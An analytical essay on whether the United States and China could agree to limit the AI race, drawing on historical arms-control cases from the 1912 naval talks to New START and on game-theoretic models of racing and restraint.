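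Most proposals made before the 2026 summits asked for much less. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) argued that a dialogue could succeed this time although earlier ones had failed. CNDP, an Indian antinuclear coalition, carried a proposal that Trump and Xi reaffirm the 2024 pledge to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions and set up an AI hotline. *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) considered cooperation on the most dangerous risks more likely than a sweeping agreement to slow AI.

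None of these would limit what either country can build. Emily Otto, who is more hopeful than her CEPA colleagues, comes closer to proposing such a limit. She thinks both countries would be desperate to stop AI that was improving itself out of control, and she wants the United States to lead by banning its own laboratories from fully automating their research. The Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers* calls for a strong treaty to end reckless competition.

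There is some reason to act early. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* counts only about two dozen leading laboratories in the two countries, most with ties to the state, and argues that rules will be harder to make as commercial networks grow. But having so few laboratories makes an agreement easier to administer without necessarily giving either country more reason to sign it.

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the United States published its own plan. Premier Li Qiang presented China's ideas at a conference in Shanghai, where he also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based there. The Chinese plan gives the United Nations a central role and calls for common standards, safety testing, shared infrastructure and help for developing countries, but it sets no limit on training compute. Li warned that AI could become an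 "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and complained of restrictions on chips and talent.

So Beijing is asking mainly for access to technology and a say in its rules, while MIRI wants both powers to stop. A cap that left the United States with five times China's computing capacity would give Beijing little of what it wants. Washington also distrusts the forum. The American plan has a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, so each government tends to see the other's rules as part of the competition.

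Chinese scholarship is more hopeful about the rivalry itself. Cai argues that AI strengthens the Thucydides trap by raising the stakes in chips, military power, technical standards and public opinion, but also weakens it because the two countries share supply chains, dangers and communities of researchers. Cai calls the result "symbiotic competition" and advises China to become more self-reliant while taking part in global governance.

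These ties give each side something to lose. But shared supply chains also allow Washington to restrict China's access to chips, and Cai writes that neither country is willing to compromise on technology. If China follows the advice to become more self-reliant, one of the restraints Cai describes will weaken.

The advocates of the three policies disagree mainly about the following facts:

| Question | Stay ahead | Deter | Agree on limits |
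|---|---|---|---|
| What can a lead of a few months bring? | A lasting advantage | Dominance, if AI takes over AI research | Superintelligence that nobody can control |
| Can its makers control superintelligence? | Yes, if safety work keeps pace | Doubtful if AI designs its successors | Not with present methods |
| Can a rival detect a dangerous project in time? | Not reliably enough to trust a treaty | Yes, through spying and later inspections | Yes, if inspectors track chips and research |
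| What would make China accept limits? | American strength, if anything | Fear of losing the project | Understanding the danger and being able to check on the United States |

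## What past technology agreements between rivals achieved

Rival powers have occasionally agreed to limit military technology. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. The count includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as those in the Treaty of Versailles, and bans that many countries joined. Far fewer agreements limited a weapon that two great powers were racing each other to build.

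*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines three arms races: Iraq's weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War, great-power competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. Together they account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Governments repeatedly tried to restrain all three and mostly failed. The paper does not count how many arms races overall ended in agreement.

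### Why inspection can sink a deal

Coe and Vaynman find that fear of cheating, the usual explanation for the failures, is incomplete. A government that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors go anywhere, and its rival would then catch any violation. But the inspectors may also learn where to aim missiles, how few shells an army has or how a leader's bodyguards work. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. An agreement needs enough inspection to reveal cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better by exploiting what it has learned.

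Iraq is a stark example of how inspections meant to verify disarmament can also threaten a leader's security. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programs by 1996, yet he kept obstructing inspectors. They needed to see his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there while the United States was encouraging plots to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

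In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret while the other watches. With good enough terms, the first state will keep a deal if

d × [s + t × (1 − s)] × S ≥ d × s × G − k.

Here s is the chance that a secret program succeeds in any one period, and t is the chance that the rival detects a program that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the two sides' combined savings from a deal, G is what the cheater gains by completing its weapons instead of getting caught, k is the cost of one period's work, and d is the discount factor, as in Fearon's model. The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

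Suppose the whole stake is worth 10 and d is 0.9. Without a deal, conflict leaves the inspecting state with 5 and the other state with 3, so a deal saves 2. A cheater would get 8 if it completed a secret program, 5 more than the 3 it gets if caught, and each period of work on the program reduces its payoff by 0.1.

| Chance that a secret program succeeds in each period | Chance of detection needed, if inspectors learn nothing else | Most the inspecting state can expect from conflict before the deal fails |
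|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 6.1 |
| 30% | 56% | 5.6 |

The last column shows that a faster breakout requires closer inspection but also reduces how much inspection the two sides can accept. If what inspectors learn would raise their own government's prospects in a conflict from 5 to more than 6.1, that government can't credibly promise not to use the information, so the other side won't let the inspectors in.

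In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, however great the temptation to cheat. This result assumes that arming takes many periods and that inspectors can see everything relevant. It also assumes that each government acts as a single, calculating player, which the talks between Britain and Germany before the First World War put in doubt.

### Battleships for neutrality, 1912

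In February 1912 Britain sent its war minister, Lord Haldane, to Berlin to discuss slowing the naval race. *Doomed to failure* (Röhl, 2014) traces the initiative to two businessmen, Albert Ballin of the Hamburg shipping line Hapag and the financier Ernest Cassel in England. Germany, the rising power, was about to pass a law that would add three battleships and keep more of its fleet ready for action. Britain wanted Germany to drop the increase, or at least spread it over more years.

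The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, wanted a political promise in return. His government first proposed that if either country went to war, the other would stay benevolently neutral and try to keep the war from spreading. Britain offered only a promise not to make or join an unprovoked attack on Germany. A pledge of neutrality would have left France and Russia to face Germany alone, and if they lost, Britain would have faced a much stronger Germany with no allies. A cap on battleships could not make up for that risk, especially since Germany could abandon the cap after winning.

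Historians disagree about how firmly Germany held to its demand for absolute neutrality. *Anglo-German Relations Prior to the Great War*, a thesis on the mission, rejects the common view that Bethmann never retreated from it. But Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, not Bethmann, controlled the navy, and he wanted no negotiation with Britain until his building program was complete. He believed that a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent's had an even chance of winning. Röhl writes that the kaiser took Britain's willingness to talk as proof that his fleet was working.

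Britain and Germany could track each other's battleship construction without inspectors before the First World War, because the ships took years to build in well-known shipyards and German law set out the construction schedule. Their naval talks failed because the two governments were bargaining over what each would do in a European war.

Germany passed its naval law, and Britain responded by building faster and dividing naval duties with France. Relations then improved anyway, which Mental Floss attributes to the diplomats' cooperation in ending the First Balkan War and to Britain's evident determination to outbuild Germany whatever Germany did. Less than two years later, the two countries were at war over a crisis that had little to do with battleships.

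### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

After the First World War, the United States was in a position to outbuild Britain at sea, and Japan was rising in the Pacific. The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) caps each navy's replacement tonnage in capital ships, meaning battleships and battle cruisers:

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
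|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The first three navies therefore had a ratio of 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The signatories abandoned their building programs, apart from a few permitted ships, and scrapped many existing ships. They had six months to make a condemned ship useless for war and eighteen to finish destroying it.

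Japan's navy had wanted 70 percent of the American total, which its planners thought would let them defeat a fleet that had crossed the Pacific. Japan settled for 60 percent, and American codebreakers, who were reading Tokyo's instructions, knew that it would. But Japan also had good reasons to accept. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, it began the talks with 55 percent of America's capital ships and only 18 percent of its economic output, so it would have fallen much further behind in an open race. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that a limit would also shrink the American fleet that threatened Japan. But his chief naval aide, Katō Kanji, thought war with such a rich country was inevitable and that Japan must prepare for it as fully as possible.

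The treaty also froze fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands. The United States could not add to its defenses in the Philippines or Guam, and Britain could not add to its defenses in Hong Kong. Hawaii was exempt, as was Singapore, which lies west of the treaty's boundary at 110 degrees east. Japan accepted the same freeze on outlying islands such as Formosa. Without strong forward bases, the American navy would struggle to fight in Japanese waters, so Japan's fleet, at 60 percent of American tonnage, was in a stronger position there than the ratio suggests. Weapons and Warfare notes that this clause was meant to make the western Pacific a zone of peace but also made Japan the region's dominant military power.

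The treaty provided for no inspections. Coe and Vaynman quote a 1932 British Admiralty paper that calls investigation of ship numbers and gun sizes "clearly unnecessary", because spies and newspapers would soon report any new battleship. Spies and newspapers could miss a ship slightly over the weight limit, but small excesses mattered little.

The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and any country with conscription could expand its army quickly, so France would not accept limits without inspection. Britain refused inspection because it would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had found out, it might have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States likewise feared that Japanese inspectors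 would discover how weak its defenses in the Philippines were.

**Competition moves to cruisers.** The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited smaller warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit their number. Navies soon began building cruisers up to those limits. Britain and the United States failed to agree on a cruiser limit at Geneva in 1927. In London in 1930, they and Japan agreed to limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The London treaty's signatories also agreed not to lay down replacement battleships until the end of 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

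In Japan, the London treaty strengthened the officers who had opposed the Washington ratio. The army seized Manchuria in 1931, and in December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The next year Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed, and hid its true size so well that American intelligence underestimated it. Spies and newspapers, which had been good enough when a building program was mostly in the open, were much less reliable against a government determined to hide one.

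Coe and Vaynman conclude that the naval treaties held down spending on large warships for over a decade while other kinds of arming continued. The treaties achieved this partly because they came with a political settlement. Two companion agreements at Washington replaced Britain's alliance with Japan and set rules for foreign powers in China. After Japan broke with that settlement, it had less reason to keep the naval limits.

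### Inspection or disarmament first, 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was working to build its own. That June the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous step in the production of atomic energy, starting with uranium mines. The authority would be able to inspect any country. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no Security Council member could veto the punishment.

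The dispute was mainly about timing. Baruch proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require their destruction within three months. Inspection would come afterwards, and the veto would stay.

Baruch's and Gromyko's plans each required the rival to act first and trust the other side to follow. Under Baruch's plan, foreign inspectors would have mapped Soviet industry while the United States still had the only atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union would have had to halt its own research without knowing whether the Americans would later disarm. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its weapons before anyone could check what was happening inside the closed Soviet Union.

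At the end of 1946, the UN commission approved a report based on the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not succeed without Soviet support, because both superpowers had to carry it out. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

More goodwill might not have solved the problem. A 1951 CIA report that Coe and Vaynman cite found that freer inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but would expose more American secrets. A 1959 Soviet disarmament proposal raised the same objection from the Soviet side. The Baruch Plan also came at a bad moment in the power shift, because the United States would have to give up a nuclear monopoly that the Soviet Union could expect to end within a few years.

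### Missiles that satellites could count

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in long-range missiles, and both superpowers could photograph each other's territory from space. These changes made it possible to agree on limits, which Washington had failed to achieve in 1964 when it proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers. The 1964 plan required inspectors in missile plants, which the Soviet Union refused and American officials privately didn't want in their own plants either. The freeze would also have locked in a large American lead.

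The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements in May 1972, known as SALT I. An interim agreement froze land-based missile launchers for five years at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, with separate limits for launchers on submarines. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side only two small sites for shooting down incoming missiles, and the two governments cut this to one in 1974. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what they were meant to monitor.

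The negotiators limited launchers because each side could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, but not its stored missiles or the warheads on each missile. Both superpowers then put more warheads on the missiles they were allowed to keep. As with cruisers in the 1920s, the arms race shifted to weapons the agreement did not limit.

Besides limiting weapons, the ABM Treaty removed one reason for striking first by leaving both countries vulnerable to retaliation. A country that could shoot down most of a weakened retaliatory strike might be tempted to attack first, and its rival might fear this and build more missiles. Cameron describes how the economist Thomas Schelling in 1985 praised the 1972 agreements for promoting this kind of stability and complained that later negotiations had "gone off the tracks". Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that President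 Nixon's negotiators were pursuing disarmament, stability and American advantage all at once. This helps explain how hawks and doves could support the same treaty.

In 1983, American satellites found a serious violation of the ABM Treaty: a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation only in 1989 and then took the radar down. The United States protested throughout those six years but stayed in the treaty until 2002, when it left to build missile defenses.

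### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature a month before SALT I was signed, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but included no inspections. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and thought nuclear weapons made them unnecessary, so it had little to lose by signing a ban it could not check.

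The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons program. Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, employed tens of thousands of people and worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

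A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters, and a militarily useful quantity of germs fits in a small room, so satellites that could count missile silos were of little use for detecting biological weapons. Inspectors would have needed short-notice access to laboratories across each country, where they might also have learned commercial secrets and which diseases each army could not yet defend against. Even after the Soviet biological weapons program came to light, the United States opposed routine inspections, largely to protect its own biodefense research.

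The ban may still have discouraged countries that had little interest in such weapons, but it did not restrain the United States' main rival. Washington could not prove this for almost two decades.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

Intermediate-range ground-launched missiles were harder to count than silos because they traveled on trucks and could move at night. Each side had a reason to remove them, since American missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory in minutes and Soviet SS-20s could hit most of Europe. But neither side could confirm by satellite alone that the other had stopped making them.

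In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place connected with such missiles, but the Soviet Union refused. When agreement began to look possible, American officials had second thoughts, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right to visit plants working on stealth aircraft and radar. The CIA recommended doing without inspections.

One Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had an identical first stage, so inspectors at the gate couldn't tell them apart in their canisters. The United States partly solved this problem by developing an X-ray scanner that could distinguish them by measuring the second stage, without revealing much else about the permitted missile. Inspectors could then monitor one factory on each side and make short-notice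 visits to a list of declared sites.

Soviet politics also changed. Coe and Vaynman report that Mikhail Gorbachev's government came to believe the army opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect real secrets. The 1987 treaty required both sides to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 they had destroyed almost 2,700, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

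The United States and the Soviet Union did not fully trust each other. Vaynman describes Reagan's advisers arguing in a Miami hotel room in September 1987 over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. She argues that this uncertainty helped. American officials saw no point in an agreement while they were sure the Soviets would cheat, but once they were unsure, they had reason to try one, provided that inspections guarded against the worst case.

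The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China, which had never signed the treaty, had built a large force of the missiles it banned. An arms limit that binds only two powers can put both at a disadvantage when a third is rising.

### Nuclear arsenals after New START

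New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on February 5, 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, the Biden administration extended it unconditionally for five years in 2021. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, lists three other agreements that had already collapsed, covering intermediate-range missiles, observation flights and conventional forces in Europe.

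New START's inspections stopped well before its limits expired. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. Isachenkov (2023) reported in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* that Russia had stopped sending information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests. Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits.

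President Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing those limits for another year if the United States did the same. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), Washington preferred to seek a better deal that included China. The two governments reportedly made a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a successor to New START (Lewis and Stein, 2026). That period ended in August with no replacement. In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva complained that the United States was ready to return stored warheads to its missiles and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti (2026). In September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026).

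Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. In *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report that the three leaders reaffirmed that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it and did not commit to reducing their arsenals. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, according to the same Reuters report.

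No binding treaty now limits American and Russian strategic arsenals. The remaining restraints are cost, the capacity of weapons factories and each government's fear of provoking the other. Each country can still watch the other's silos and submarines by satellite, but neither can send inspectors to count the warheads inside. Too little time has passed since February to show how much the treaty mattered, because new missiles and submarines take years to build. Either country could return stored warheads to existing missiles much faster.

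### Conditions that recur

The successes and failures have several conditions in common:

| Case | A balance both could accept | A countable object | Tolerable inspection | Slow breakout | Political quarrel settled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-German talks, 1912 | Disputed | Yes | None needed | Yes | No | No agreement |
| Washington treaty, 1922 | Yes, until the 1930s | Yes | None needed | Yes | For about a decade | Limits held until 1936 |
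| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No | Partly | No | Uncertain | No | No agreement |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Satellites were enough | Yes | Partly | Limits largely held |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Large secret violation |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes, after redesign | Yes | Easing | Missiles destroyed; treaty ended in 2019 |

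Rough parity depends on each side preferring the frozen balance to the one it expects without a deal. The numbers can be unequal, as they were when Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one. In 1946 and 1964, the Soviet Union expected to improve its position by building weapons, so it had little to gain from a freeze.

**A countable object and tolerable inspection** have the broadest support as conditions for a successful agreement. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examined all 24 technologies that, by its classification, modern states have used to arm themselves. It compared how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how widely each technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Long-range missiles are distinctive and have few other uses, so states have repeatedly managed to limit them. Military and civilian uses of nuclear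 technology are harder to tell apart, but the technology is specialized enough for states to accept intensive inspections. Drones, cyber weapons and space systems are widely used, and their military uses are hard to tell from their civilian ones. Almost no agreement has emerged in this group, which the paper calls the "dead zone" and where AI software seems to belong.

Banning a technology's civilian uses as well as its military ones could make cheating easier to spot. Coe and Vaynman point out that if the powers of the 1920s had outlawed all motor vehicles, any truck would have been evidence of a violation. No government would have accepted such a ban. Outside inspectors, better sensors and more open societies can also ease the trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets, although Iraq's experience shows why a state may not trust outside inspectors to keep its secrets.

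A country that broke an agreement limiting battleships would need three years or more to build new ones, so its rivals could easily count on a slow breakout. Breakout can be much faster with biological agents, which a country with the right laboratories can produce in weeks.

**A settled political quarrel** has the weakest support of the five. The 1912 talks failed because there was no such settlement, and Japan's break with the Washington settlement helped to end the naval limits. But Nixon signed SALT I in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnam's harbors, where Soviet ships were unloading. The two superpowers were still rivals and had agreed only that neither could win an unlimited missile race.

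Six cases can't show which of these conditions is essential, particularly since the conditions tend to occur together. The cases are also among the best-known agreements and failures, and lesser-known attempts might suggest different conclusions. The list is more useful for identifying where a proposed agreement is likely to fail than for predicting whether governments will sign it.

### Whether agreements prevented war or followed from peace

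The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that states can agree on useful arms limits only when they are unlikely to fight and so don't need them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, adds that Washington often keeps observing an agreement long after its opponents have stopped, because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The six years of protest over the Krasnoyarsk radar support this complaint, although the Soviet Union eventually dismantled the radar.

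Some of the record fits Gray's argument. Britain accepted American power long before the two countries agreed to a common limit on battleships. The largest cuts in nuclear weapons came as the Cold War was ending. The naval treaties did not stop Japan's leaders when they chose expansion.

But good relations and agreements have often not gone together. Britain and Germany grew friendlier in 1913 without a naval treaty, while the United States and the Soviet Union reached an arms control agreement during the Vietnam War. A statistical study by Tobias Risse, summarized in Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control*, found that rivalry with another major power does not substantially change a major power's support for arms control. Rivalry makes limits harder to accept, but it also makes limits on the rival more valuable. Fear of war doesn't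 reliably produce agreements either. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger doubts that the false alarms of the Cold War made governments much more open to arms control.

Arms treaties between rivals saved money on battleships, halted a race in missile defenses and removed a class of missiles that left leaders only minutes to decide whether an attack was real. The last two changes reduced the danger of war by making a panicked first strike less likely, even if war would probably not have broken out without them. We can't know whether the Cold War treaties prevented a war, because fear of nuclear retaliation might have kept the peace on its own.

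Arms limits also make it easier to notice when a rival's intentions change. Japan had to announce in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which gave Britain and the United States two years' warning that the naval arms race would resume. Other countries got no such warning under the Biological Weapons Convention, because the Soviet Union could secretly break it without leaving.

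## Whether each side would rather stop than race

The Soviet Union may have kept making biological weapons after 1972 because it wanted to be the only side that had them, or because it never believed that the United States had given them up. Proof of American compliance might have persuaded it to stop, but only if distrust was its motive. An agreement on AI likewise depends on what Washington and Beijing each want most.

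### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or stop. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both stop, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. The numbers are invented and show only how much each side prefers one outcome to another.

These payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side prefers to race whatever the other does. If China stops, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by stopping. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by stopping. China reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both stopped. A promise to stop doesn't help unless each side expects to suffer later for breaking it. Otherwise, each would break it even if it were certain that the other would keep it. *Against racing to AGI* points out that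 the case for racing relies on the situation being a prisoner's dilemma, and disputes that it is one.

The picture leaves out the danger of the race itself. Suppose that any race, whether by one side or both, also costs both sides an expected loss of x from accidents or loss of control. The payoffs to the United States are then:

| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States stops** | 3 | −x |
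| **United States races** | 5 − x | 1 − x |

If China races, the United States is better off by 1 if it races too. But if China stops and x exceeds 2, racing brings the United States 5 − x, which is less than the 3 it gets by stopping. The game is then a stag hunt, named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, though any of them may leave to chase a hare. Each side prefers to stop if it is sure the other will, and to race if it isn't.

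How sure does it have to be? Compared with racing, stopping gains x − 2 if the other side stops and loses 1 if the other side races. If q is the chance that the other side stops, stopping is worthwhile when

q × (x − 2) ≥ 1 − q,

which simplifies to

q ≥ 1/(x − 1).

When x is barely above 2, a government would rather stop than race only if it is almost certain that its rival will stop too. At x = 3 a 50% chance is enough, and at x = 5 a 25% chance is enough.

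Two governments that distrust each other deeply could therefore both stop if the race frightened them enough. But each would also have to believe that the other was frightened enough. If Washington puts x at 5 and thinks Beijing puts it at 1, it will expect Beijing to race and will race too. Some trust is needed however large x is, because in this game a government that stops alone suffers the same disaster as one that races.

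That would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. Suppose each side's payoff falls by 3 if one side races and by 5 if both do, because a lone racer has time to be careful. If its rival races, a government then gets −3 by stopping and −4 by racing. If its rival stops, it gets 3 by stopping and 2 by racing. It should stop in either case, even if it doesn't trust its rival.

The loss x is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do. If the probability is 10 percent, x exceeds 2 only if the harm is greater than 20, which is four times the gap of 5 between racing alone and stopping alone. A leader who has human extinction in mind may easily accept that a disaster would be that bad. But if a leader thinks the harm would be no greater than the gap, they would have to consider a disaster more than 40 percent likely for x to exceed 2.

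### Whether the danger is large enough

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from two assumptions they attribute to advocates of racing: superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival. If so, three dangers make racing less attractive. A rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, as advocates of MAIM also argue. The makers could lose control of a system able to defeat a superpower, or they could use it to overthrow their own government.

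They conclude that a state would break an agreement only if it thought the other side was breaking it, so an agreement could hold even if verification were far from perfect. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts both assumptions. But their claim that any non-negligible chance of disaster would lead both countries to prefer mutual restraint goes too far. If the payoff for racing alone were 9 instead of 5, x would have to exceed 6 before either side preferred to stop. A government that wants dominance as well as survival may value racing alone that highly.

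Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe must be to change each side's choice. In their model, a state either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses. When two states are level and the winner takes everything, one version of their formulas gives these results:

| Cost of a catastrophe, where a safe win is worth 1 | Best choice for each state |
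|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Pause if the other will |
| Above about 8.9 | Pause whatever the other does |

This changes when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. When the model sets the harm from a catastrophe between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader does best to pause while the laggard races to catch up. American opponents of a pause fear that China would do much the same if the United States paused. However, a state that "pauses" in this model still develops AI, with maximum care, and can still win, so the results apply more to caution than to a complete halt.

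### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model of how careful the racers will be if none of them stops. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

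A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε. The gain and loss balance when

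s = μ/(e × n),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The paper's formulas for this and two other cases give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
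| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer, and in these examples so does having fewer teams. Surprisingly, information tends to make the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak cuts safety to make up for it, and teams that learn they are close to each other cut safety to get ahead. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, as in the fourth row, the race is safer if every team knows everything than if each team knows only about itself.

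*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so the team with the highest score doesn't always win. In this version, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead is nearly certain to decide the race. Otherwise openness reduces the danger, because states compete less when they discover a wide gap between them.

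One of their examples is the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. But the United States still built more than 1,000 by 1965, so ignorance of Soviet numbers can't fully explain the buildup.

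These models concern what each side knows about its rival's capabilities, but in a stag hunt each side's choice depends on whether it expects the other to stop. If inspectors could confirm that both sides had stopped without revealing how close each was to superintelligence, they would build trust without encouraging either side to race.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which states can wait to use a technology until they understand it better. In the model, the most dangerous rival can be one that is behind but still able to win. If it is hostile enough, it will use a technology it barely understands, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. A rival with no real chance gives up, and one that catches up can be more careful. If this applies to AI, export controls that leave China slightly behind and more hostile could be riskier than either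 a tie or a very wide gap.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar result. Players who were losing chose unsafe development more often, and players also reacted to their opponent's last move. People's behaviour in a game is a weak guide to how governments behave, but the result suggests that the temptation isn't limited to perfectly calculating players.

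Stafford and his coauthors also find that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one of their examples with low enmity, both states hold back from the most powerful version they can build if each use carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster. Below about 17 percent, they always use it. The same thing can happen in the stag hunt. If safety research lowers x from 2.1 to 1.9, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again, and two governments that would have stopped and received 3 each now race and get −0.9 each. Safety research is still valuable if it lowers the risk a lot, but a modest improvement could remove the fear that kept both sides from racing.

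### How leaders see the danger

Trump and Xi spoke differently about AI in autumn 2026. In September, Trump repeated to reporters in Ireland that whoever wins at AI wins, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). At the White House later that month, Xi said that AI must remain "always under human control". He added that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse, according to China's account of the talks, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). The title of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) indicates that they had moved no closer by their November meeting in Shenzhen.

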